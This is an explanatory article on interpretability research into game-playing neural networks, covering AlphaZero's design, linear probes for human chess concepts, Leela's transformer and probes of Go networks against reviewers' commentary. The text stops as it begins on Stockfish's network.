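# Human concepts inside game-playing neural networks: what interpretability research has found

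## The networks, the games and what a concept is

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some researchers in the field study networks that play chess, Go, Hex or Othello, or that solve puzzles such as Sokoban. In Go, two players surround territory with stones; in Hex, each player tries to join two opposite sides of the board; in Othello, a player captures discs by trapping them between two of their own; and in Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. People have studied some of these games for centuries and have words for what they see on the board, such as a fork in chess (one piece attacking two at once) or a ladder in Go (a zigzag chase of stones that are one move from capture). A network converts a position into a long series of numbers, which it then uses to produce a move. Researchers want to know whether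 anything in those numbers corresponds to the concepts players have named.

### The networks

Much of this work starts from AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) of the company DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It has two parts. One is a neural network that takes a position $s$ and returns a pair of outputs,

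$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s),$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each move, $v$ is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The output stages that compute $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ are the policy head and the value head. The other part is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which plays out one imagined line after another from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet visited often. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the search visited most.

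Training began from random parameters. AlphaZero played against itself, with 800 simulated lines for each move, and an optimiser adjusted the network after each batch of positions to make the following quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $z$ is the actual result of the game (−1, 0 or 1) and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution over moves produced by the search. The first term pulls the value head towards real results, the second pulls the policy head towards the search's distribution, and the third keeps the parameters small. The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so the network has a stronger policy to imitate. After nine hours of training and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues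 had supplied the rules and a board-shaped input, but no human games or advice about strategy.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) took a chess network of this kind apart in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, and the longer 2021 version of the paper gives its layout in full. The input is a stack of 119 grids, each of 8×8 numbers. Twelve of them mark where each type of piece of each colour stands now; most of the others repeat this for the seven preceding positions, and the rest record castling rights, repetitions and similar matters. Twenty blocks then transform the stack in turn. Each block applies convolutions, which are small filters that compute the same combination of a 3×3 patch of squares everywhere on the board. There are 256 filters, so each block ends with 8×8×256 = 16,384 numbers. A block adds to what came before it instead of starting afresh:

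$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{z}^{l}$ is the output of block $l$, $g^{l}$ is the block's own computation and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A network with this additive design is a residual network. McGrath and colleagues left the tree search aside and studied the network alone. Whatever AlphaZero works out only by comparing many lines in its search is therefore outside their results, although training keeps pulling $\mathbf{p}$ towards the search's conclusions.

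Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero that also learns from self-play. Its older networks are convolutional, while its newer ones are transformers, the architecture that also underlies language models. A transformer divides its input into tokens and keeps a separate vector for each. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes each token's input as 112 numbers, 96 of which record what stood on that square in the current position and the seven before it. In every layer, attention heads carry information between squares, and a small network then processes each square separately. Both add their results to the square's running vector, called the residual stream. The policy head scores moves, identifying each by the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to.

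*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the same Leela network as *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). The network has 15 layers, with 24 attention heads in each layer and 768 numbers per square. Having separate numbers for each square helps interpretability researchers, who can look at what the network computes on f7, or overwrite the numbers there and leave the other 63 squares alone. AlphaZero's convolutional layers also keep the board's layout, but a 3×3 filter reaches only one square further at each step. It therefore takes at least seven convolutions to carry information from a bishop on a1 to a rook on h8, while an attention head can do this in one step.

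Leela has a little more chess knowledge built in than AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues report that its designers attached to each square a list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, so a component that follows knight's moves in Leela is partly the designers' work. The newer design also plays better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) replaced a convolutional network with a transformer of about the same size and gained more than 100 points of Elo, the chess rating scale. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 per cent. Versions of Leela with transformers have beaten Stockfish in several major computer tournaments.

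Some game networks receive only a record of the moves, never the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and its only task was to predict the next move from the moves so far. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a similar model on the text of 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. Such a model has to infer even that there is a knight on f3, whereas AlphaZero and Leela receive this as input. But because Karvonen's model learned from human games, imitation is an obvious explanation for any strategic concept it contains.

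### Units, directions and features

An activation is any number that a network computes for a given input, and the activations of one layer form a vector. Each coordinate of that vector is a unit, or neuron. In a convolutional network, the same unit is repeated on all 64 squares of the board, and the grid of copies is called a channel.

The simplest hope is that a concept has its own unit. It need not. Take an invented layer with three units and the concept of the bishop pair, which a player has while both the light-squared and the dark-squared bishop are still on the board (players value the pair because the two bishops together can reach every square). Suppose four positions produce these activations:

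| Position | Bishop pair | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 − Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, few pieces left | yes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, many pieces left | yes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C, few pieces left | no | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| D, many pieces left | no | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

No single unit separates the positions with the pair from those without it. Unit 1 shows only how many pieces remain. Unit 2 is 1 or 4 with the pair and 2 or 5 without it, so no threshold can separate the two groups. But subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives 1 when the player has the pair and 0 otherwise. The weights in this subtraction, (1, −1, 0), define a direction in the layer's three-dimensional space, and the concept lies along it.

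A linear probe is a procedure for finding such weights from examples. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations. If a researcher adds half of (1, −1, 0) to position D, the vector (5, 5, 0) becomes (5.5, 4.5, 0). The difference between the first two units rises from 0 to 1, as if the missing bishop had returned, while their sum, which in this example mostly reflects the number of pieces, stays at 10. Setting unit 1 to zero would change both the difference and the sum.

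Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and a concept in them need not follow a straight line. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks represent features of their input as directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is so loose that it is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a specified model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. A failed linear probe therefore means that nobody found a direction for this version of the concept in this layer, but the network may still hold the information in another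 form.

The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers have applied it to single neurons, to directions and to the nodes of circuits, which are small subnetworks that account for a behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the unclear nature of features among the field's most significant open questions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature's activation both to predict a concept and to influence the behaviour that goes with it. Studies that decompose a network into parts generally require less. They define a feature as a direction, or another learned component, that the decomposition method treats as one meaningful part of the computation. It need not match anything a player would recognise.

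### Two definitions of a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, chosen in advance by a person, that assigns a number to each position. For the bishop pair, with $\mathbf{z}^0$ as the position in the form the network receives it, the function is

$$c(\mathbf{z}^0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a bishop pair,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Other concepts take a range of values. The difference in the number of pawns is a whole number, and mobility, which measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's, is a score on a continuous scale. Because the definition doesn't refer to networks, a researcher can compute $c$ for a hundred thousand positions and then check whether some layer's activations vary with it. But the function may not capture the idea well. A strong player's sense that a piece is active takes into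 account which squares matter and how the opponent can respond, and a formula for mobility captures some of this at best.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it is useful for some task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who has grasped what a beak is can identify beaks in birds. They therefore test a concept by whether one agent can pass it to another and help the second agent solve a task. They represent a concept as a vector in the network's activation space, and no human needs to have a name for it. This let them look for chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack.

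Something can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A person can write down a function that no network computes, and a vector that helps a network play may not match any function that anyone has thought to write. Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts without a natural human description, and observe that most research has kept to concepts that people readily understand. A list of the human concepts found in a network is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network people understand.

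### Why games

In most domains it is hard to say what a network should contain. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that nobody has a list of the true features of ordinary language models against which to check a method. Researchers can write such a list for chess or Othello models because a short program can check the features of any position, such as whether a chess position has a knight on f3.

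Chess engines can provide reference values for less tangible ideas. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat evaluates a position as a weighted sum of handwritten features, including material, pawn structure, king safety, mobility and the bishop pair. Each feature already fits McGrath and colleagues' definition of a concept, and the team added 116 of its own. In endgames the reference can be perfect, because precomputed tables give the best move in every position with up to six pieces and in some with seven. Elsewhere it is good but imperfect, since Stockfish's raw evaluation counts as accurate only in quiet positions, those without pending captures or checks, as Silver and colleagues explain. AlphaZero is also the stronger player, so when its network disagrees with a Stockfish score, Stockfish may be wrong.

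The other reason is self-play. Researchers had found units for recognisable things in image classifiers and traces of grammar in language models, but people had produced the data for all of these networks and chosen the classifiers' categories, which could explain the human concepts inside them. McGrath and colleagues turned to AlphaZero because it learned from its own games, without human data or labels. If a network trained this way still computes something like king safety, the concept probably comes more from chess itself than from how people play it. The inference is weaker for networks trained on human games.

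### Three questions about a match

A researcher who suspects that a network has the concept of the bishop pair can test, among other things, whether the concept is decodable, that is, whether a simple model can read it off the activations. The network can't add information about the position, because everything it computes comes from the input, but it can put that information into a form that a simple model can read, and decodability measures this. McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts decodable in AlphaZero, and they state that their method shows correlation, not causation.

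A decodable concept may have no effect on play. The network uses the concept if changing its value in the activations, and nothing else, would change the move or the evaluation.

A direction may also differ from the concept that people have. For example, it might actually track whether the player has traded a knight for a bishop. Such a direction would agree with the bishop pair in many middlegames and might well influence the choice of move, but it would be wrong in positions where both players still have both bishops. A high score on typical positions does not rule out this kind of mismatch. Players also know why the bishop pair is worth having and when it is not, which a label of 1 or 0 does not capture.

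Researchers use five kinds of evidence to answer these questions. Probes test whether a concept can be decoded from a layer. Behavioural tests give the network positions where the right move depends on the concept, and record what it plays. Decomposition breaks the activations into units or learned features and compares each with known concepts. Interventions change the activations during a computation and measure the effect on the output. They include ablation (removing a component's contribution), activation patching (copying in activations from another position) and steering. Experiments with human experts test whether strong players can recognise what a network has learned, or learn it themselves.

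## Linear probes in AlphaZero's chess network

McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, in a study released in 2021 and published in final form in 2022. The team came mostly from DeepMind and Google and included Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. Probing requires only a set of positions, a function that computes the concept, and the network's activations. The team trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps and saved copies of the network, or checkpoints, along the way. At each checkpoint and in each of the 20 blocks, they measured how well a linear model could recover the concepts from the activations. Later work on chess networks has copied much of their method.

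### The concepts and the positions

Part of the concept list comes from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, the engine that AlphaZero beat. McGrath and colleagues used its total score as well as individual features such as threats, passed pawns and space. A total of 0.25 is a slight advantage for White and −1.48 a big advantage for Black, according to the chess journalist Peter Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*. The researchers chose this old version of Stockfish so that they could refer to observations in *Game Changer* (2019), in which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had compared its judgement with AlphaZero's.

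The team wrote the other 116 concepts itself. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, or whether it has a pawn pinned to its king (a pawn that shields the king from an attacking piece). Others cover forks, contested files, and pawn structure.

The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from the archive of the chess software company ChessBase. They computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position in these games, removed duplicates, and sampled from the remaining positions. For each continuous concept, they used 100,000 positions to fit the probe, 30,000 to tune it and another 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some of these concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

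The positions used to examine AlphaZero came from human games, although it was trained without any. That makes sense for concepts that people devised, but the scores might differ on positions AlphaZero reaches in its own play. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke applied the same method to small variants of chess, for which no database of human games exists, and sampled positions from games between checkpoints of their own networks. To keep the sample from favouring the networks under test, they used many checkpoints and added noise to the choice of moves.

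### Fitting and scoring a probe

Take a concept $c$ and the activations $\mathbf{z}^l$ of block $l$, which are 16,384 numbers. For a continuous concept, the probe is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

$$g_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{z}^l) = \mathbf{w}^\top[\mathbf{z}^l, 1].$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe passes the same sum through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. McGrath and colleagues looked for the weights that solve

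$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; L\big(g_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{z}^l),\, c(\mathbf{z}^0)\big) + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{w}\|_1,$$

where $L$ is the squared difference between the probe's prediction and the true value of the concept, averaged over the training positions. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. With more than 16,000 weights to adjust, a probe can fit accidents of its training positions. The penalty makes every nonzero weight costly, so most weights end up at exactly zero and the probe relies on a limited number of activations. The researchers set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by cross-validation. They fitted new weights for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint, and the network itself never changed during the fitting.

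They scored continuous concepts by the coefficient of determination on the test positions,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_i$ is the true value for position $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose, for illustration, that Stockfish's scores have a standard deviation of two pawns. An $r^2$ of 0.75 then leaves the probe with a typical error of one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that 50 per cent counts as zero. A probe that answers 90 per cent of positions correctly scores 0.8.

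A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. The concept may be easy to read from the input. Material count, for example, is a weighted sum of the input grids, with a weight of 9 on every square of the queen grid, 5 on every square of the rook grid and so on, and negative weights for the opponent's pieces. The team therefore also fitted probes to the raw input. They fitted others to the network before training, because even random filters spread the input over thousands of new combinations, some of which may match a concept by chance. Finally, they gave the probes random labels to predict. Those probes scored zero everywhere, which shows that the method doesn't produce good scores when there is no concept to find.

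### Reading a what-when-where plot

Probing one concept at every depth and checkpoint produces a grid of scores. McGrath and colleagues drew each grid as a surface and called it a "what-when-where plot", because it shows what concept they probed for, when in training it became readable, and where in the network. One horizontal axis is the training step, the other is the depth, and the height is the score. Two of the controls are edges of the surface, with the untrained network at step 0 and the raw input, which is the same at every checkpoint, at depth 0.

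In such a plot for Stockfish's total score, probe accuracy late in training rises over roughly the first half of the network and then levels off. After a million steps, it is highest at block 10. Accuracy at that block is poor early in training and improves sharply around 32,000 steps, about 3 per cent of the way through the run. The rise with depth shows which blocks make Stockfish's evaluation easier to read from the network, and the rise during training shows when they began to do so.

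Information theorists call the quantity that rises here predictive V-information. It is the information about one thing that an observer with limited computing ability can extract from another. If the observer can use only linear functions, this quantity is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best such function.

### What the probes found

For many concepts, probe scores are low for the input and the untrained network, and stay low until about training step 32,000. After that, they rise quickly with depth and then level off, typically after block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by the middle, and that the later blocks either select the move or compute things missing from the concept list. Results from a different architecture are consistent with the idea that late layers contribute heavily to choosing a move. When Sandmann and colleagues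 fed the intermediate activations of Leela's 15-layer transformer to its policy head, the chosen moves were weak through most of the layers, and the last three layers added more than 1,100 Elo points.

Mate threats, where the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn, are an exception to the common pattern because their score keeps rising through the later blocks. Unlike a count of pieces, mate threats depend on what could happen next, so the researchers interpret the continued rise as a sign that the network is still working out some direct consequences of the opponent's replies.

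Other concepts become harder to read again. The scores for Stockfish's threats and imbalance functions, the latter of which adjusts the piece count for combinations such as the bishop pair, peak and then decline. The material score also becomes less predictable from the later blocks after about 100,000 steps. AlphaZero was getting stronger over the same period, so it is unlikely to have stopped detecting threats. It may have replaced something close to Stockfish's formula with its own version, which agrees with the formula less often. Sadler and Regan's book offers some support for this explanation in the case of imbalance, because they had noticed from AlphaZero's games that it judges unequal trades of pieces differently from Stockfish 8. But a decline could also mean that the later blocks keep the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or drop it after using it. *Exploring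 Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a similar trend in a more recent chess network, where human concepts fade in the deeper layers.

Several concepts about pawns were barely decodable at any point. AlphaZero may ignore these features or represent them in a way the probes did not detect.

The team trained AlphaZero a second time from different random parameters and got similar plots, so the patterns are not an accident of one run. DeepMind did not release the network, so Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used an older family of open Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts and a set of random labels. The network learned to represent being in check first, and soon afterwards threats to either queen, while concepts about pawns were strongest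 in the earlier blocks. Hammersborg and Strümke describe a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. They could judge this only by comparing the shapes of the plots, because a given Leela checkpoint has no exact counterpart in AlphaZero's training. They also tested far fewer concepts than the original study. Still, their results make it unlikely that the main patterns depend on something peculiar to DeepMind's closed system.

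### The probe's largest errors

Even the best probe did not predict Stockfish's total score perfectly. The errors could come from noise, from real disagreement between the two programs, or from both. To investigate, McGrath and colleagues took the most accurate probe, from block 10 after a million training steps, and examined the test positions where its error was above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

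Such an error can occur when Black's queen has just taken White's queen and White can recapture immediately. White is a queen down, so Stockfish's formula gives White a very low score, but the material may be level again one move later. The probe's prediction from AlphaZero's activations is closer to the score after the recapture.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the two engines search. Stockfish searches further when it meets a series of captures, which compensates for what the formula leaves out in the middle of an exchange. AlphaZero's search has no such extension, so it can stop halfway through an exchange and use the network's evaluation of that position. An evaluation that left out the recapture would badly distort the search, so training pushes the network to account for the next capture.

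Random errors would be unlikely to involve a queen exchange in all 12 positions. The team also trained the probe to match Stockfish's score even where that score is misleading, so the pattern probably comes from AlphaZero's activations rather than from how the probe was fitted. But the team noticed the pattern only after selecting the most extreme cases, and 12 positions is a small sample. McGrath and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and claim only a minimal form of look-ahead. Interventions on Leela's activations later provided firmer evidence. The outliers also affect how to interpret the other scores. If AlphaZero looks further ahead than the formula in some positions, a probe that predicts the formula imperfectly may be picking up a better evaluation.

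### Explaining the network's evaluation

Whether a concept has anything to do with AlphaZero's evaluation is a separate matter, and McGrath and colleagues approached it by working from the outside. They took the values of several concepts for a position, without looking at the activations at all, and tried to predict the output of the value head from them:

$$\hat{v}(\mathbf{z}^0) = \tanh\big(\mathbf{w}^\top[c_1(\mathbf{z}^0), \ldots, c_N(\mathbf{z}^0), 1]\big).$$

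Tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, and the value head also ends with tanh. The team chose the weights that minimise the absolute error over 100,000 positions and repeated the fit at each checkpoint. A large weight means the network's evaluation tends to move with the concept when the other concepts in the formula stay fixed.

In the simplest version, the concepts were the differences in how many pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens each player had, in positions where at least one of these counts differed. Dividing each weight by the weight for a pawn gives the network's implied piece values. After 128,000 training steps, these had settled near the values beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero had to discover these values itself, but they are weak evidence about how it works internally. Extra pieces help players win, so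 any program that predicts results well will produce roughly these weights, whether or not some part of it counts pieces.

The version with Stockfish's broader concepts is more informative because it shows an order of learning. The formula contained material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, space and threats, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. In the untrained network, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights of material and space were the first to differ reliably from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those of king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from about 32,000 steps, when these concepts also became much easier to decode. A ChessBase article points out that the weight of material falls again later in training as king safety gains importance, and compares this to a human beginner who first counts the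 pieces and later learns to look at the rest of the position.

In the regression, the weight for imbalance became slightly positive at 32,000 steps and then quickly returned to about zero. The probes could decode imbalance from early blocks but not from the final one, which is the only block that feeds the policy and value heads. Both results are to be expected if imbalance has no direct role in the evaluation. A concept like king safety is decodable and the evaluation varies with it, which suggests that it does have a direct role. Yet these two findings could have separate causes, because the regression would give the same weight if the value head relied on some other quantity that usually rises and falls with Stockfish's king-safety score.

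### Openings

The opening gave the team a way to compare AlphaZero's development with that of human chess, for which ChessBase has games going back more than 500 years. They measured how varied White's first moves are by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of move $m$. A player who chose evenly among all 20 legal first moves would have an entropy of 4.32 bits, and the untrained network's policy head was at that value. After a million steps it averaged 2.86 bits over several training runs, which is as varied as an even choice among about seven moves.

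Human practice changed in the opposite direction. Between 1400 and 1800, almost everyone in the surviving records opened with 1.e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. Players gradually came to accept 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3, and by the end of the twentieth century the entropy in top-level games was 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among three or four moves. The comparison is not quite fair, because AlphaZero's history includes its own games as a beginner, whereas the human records come from many relatively expert players who learned from one another. The researchers also warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's eventual preference for 1.d4, because its training games are fast and include deliberate randomness.

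AlphaZero's opening preferences formed quickly. For the first 25,000 training steps, its policy head spread probability almost evenly over all moves. Over roughly the next 30,000 steps, it came to favour 1.d4 and 1.e4. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the combined probability it gave to four replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) rose from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. This happened just after AlphaZero had mostly learned the importance of material, which McGrath and colleagues date to between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and while mobility was becoming part of its evaluation. They suggest that the network needed these concepts before it could recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this, but AlphaZero was improving at almost everything over the same steps, and no experiment withheld a concept to test whether the openings would suffer.

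The training runs did not all end with the same openings. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), Black can attack the bishop with 3...a6 or play the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6. For a long time experts considered the Berlin slightly inferior. Its reputation changed after Kramnik used it against Garry Kasparov in their world championship match in 2000, and many players now rate the two moves equal. The policy heads of four separately trained networks gave Black's third moves these probabilities:

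| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Each of the four networks strongly prefers one of the two main moves, but they split evenly between them. A strong preference in one network therefore does not prove that the move is better. Nenad Tomašev, a co-author, told Doggers that he had wanted to know whether chess theory has a natural order of development. The team could use AlphaZero as a "Petri dish" for this question because, unlike human history, its training can be rerun as often as needed. Judging by these runs, AlphaZero learns basic concepts in a fairly stable order, but its choice between two good openings can depend on chance.

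### Kramnik's assessment

Kramnik studied games between versions of AlphaZero from four points in a single training run, and wrote his assessment before seeing the team's other results. Each version played the next one. The network from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000. The network from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. For the last pairing, 128,000 steps against 64,000, the paper lists 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, a total of 80 games rather than the 100 stated for each pairing.

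In Kramnik's view, the earliest version valued the pieces crudely. It misjudged material in complicated positions and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version from 32,000 steps evaluated material well. That version differed from the next mainly in king safety. It underestimated attacks on its own king and long-term sacrifices made for such attacks, and it overestimated its own attacking chances. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a sacrifice, defended well and won with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference between the last two versions in quiet positional play and in endgames.

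This order, with material before king safety, matches the regression on the value head. The agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because the methods are so different. The regression fits a formula to evaluations of positions from human games, while the other method is a grandmaster's reading of games that AlphaZero played against itself. Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. To test this, the team had versions of AlphaZero play from sharp openings, such as the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and from quieter ones, such as the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. They regarded the results as circumstantial support at most.

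### The question of cause

McGrath and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero's network contains many human concepts, at least in part, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play or represent positions like a human. They took this as a reason to expect human concepts in other systems, including those that learn without human data. They did not claim to have explained how AlphaZero plays. Their list of concepts accounts for little of the computation in the later blocks, and a separate attempt to break the activations into parts by matrix factorisation left most of the parts in those blocks unexplained. Kramnik told Doggers that some of the patterns AlphaZero finds meaningful make little sense to humans, and he suspected that people might be missing something important about chess.

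The study also leaves open whether AlphaZero uses the concepts that the probes found. Methods exist for estimating a concept's causal effect, but they require a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which others. McGrath and colleagues had no reliable graph for AlphaZero and preferred not to assume one that might misrepresent the network, so they recorded activations without altering any. A probe might recover king safety from block 10 with high accuracy even if later blocks did not use the activations it relies on. The team acknowledges that confounded concepts make this problem worse.

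## Probes in Go, Stockfish and human-imitating chess networks

McGrath and colleagues could take many of their concepts from Stockfish's evaluation formula, but Go players rely on ideas that are much harder to define, such as *sente* (roughly, having the initiative) and *shape* (the quality of a group of stones). *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) therefore took its labels from what people had written about games.

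### Labels from Go commentary

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a volunteer service that ran from 1994 to 2016. Players submitted their games, and higher-rated players reviewed them move by move. Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 games and used the 9,524 played on full-size boards, which contain 458,182 comments. Half of the comments are no longer than 14 words.

The team labeled each position by checking which of the 30 most frequent Go terms appeared in its comment. If a reviewer writes that a move makes bad shape and leaves the opponent a sente move, the position gets a 1 for "shape", a 1 for "sente" and a 0 for the other 28 terms, even if the board also has a wall of stones or a group in atari (one move from capture).

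Such labels are very noisy. Reviewers often don't mention an atari or an eye (an empty space surrounded by one player's stones) because both players can see it, and they mention things that never happened in the game. Some terms also have everyday meanings, such as "me", a Go word for an eye that is probably the pronoun in most comments.

For comparison, the researchers wrote rules that detect four patterns directly on the board: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. The rule for a wall, for instance, looks for a line of at least four adjacent stones of one colour. Such labels are exact, but the rules take work to write and may not match what players mean. The researchers did not attempt a rule for sente. Language models can now do some of this work. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had them write yes-or-no concept functions, though they used these to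 explain moves rather than to probe a network.

Tomlin and colleagues probed two Go networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement in the manner of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The team fitted a linear probe for each label at every layer, including the raw board. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random position with the label above a random position without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For each label they reported the best layer:

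| Word in the comment | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| joseki | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| ko | repetitive capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
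| shape | quality of a group | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The 30 words average 0.68 in the imitation network and 0.70 in ELF OpenGo, while the four patterns average 0.96 and 0.98. Much of this gap comes from the labels. Eyes, cuts and walls appear in both lists, and the networks' activations predict whether the pattern is present far better than whether a reviewer will mention it.

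As controls for the word predictions, the team probed an untrained copy of the imitation network, which gave clearly lower scores, and tried to predict 60 ordinary words, such as "the" and "hope". Go terms were significantly easier to predict than these control words, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that it tends to appear alongside particular Go concepts. The probes could also be predicting Go terms from such associations, since a probe can use anything about a position that makes a reviewer likely to choose a word. The three best-predicted terms all apply mainly to the opening, so a probe could partly predict them by counting stones.

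Probes decoded the patterns best from early layers and the commentary words best from middle to late ones. The early peak is unsurprising because simple rules can find the patterns on the raw board. Tomlin and colleagues take the late peak as a sign that the networks build up abstractions like those in written commentary. But reviewers comment on the choice of move, and the late layers compute that choice, so these layers may instead predict which aspects of a position are worth commenting on without representing each idea separately.

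The two networks' scores correlate at 0.97 across words, even though one network learned by imitating recorded games and the other by reinforcement learning. Part of this agreement must come from the shared labels, because a badly labelled word will score poorly in any network. Differences between the networks are also hard to interpret. For example, ko is easier to decode in ELF OpenGo, but the two networks receive information about ko in different forms.

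Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns. They were easier to decode in ELF OpenGo than in the imitation network. Tomlin and colleagues reported only anecdotally that the imitation network often misplayed ladders, whereas a study of Hex systematically tested the link between decoding and play.

### Stockfish's own network

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's neural network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. The engine gained 80 Elo points in version 12, when it became able to evaluate positions with a neural network instead of its handwritten formula. Version 14.1, which they studied, still included both, so they could compare the network with the formula.

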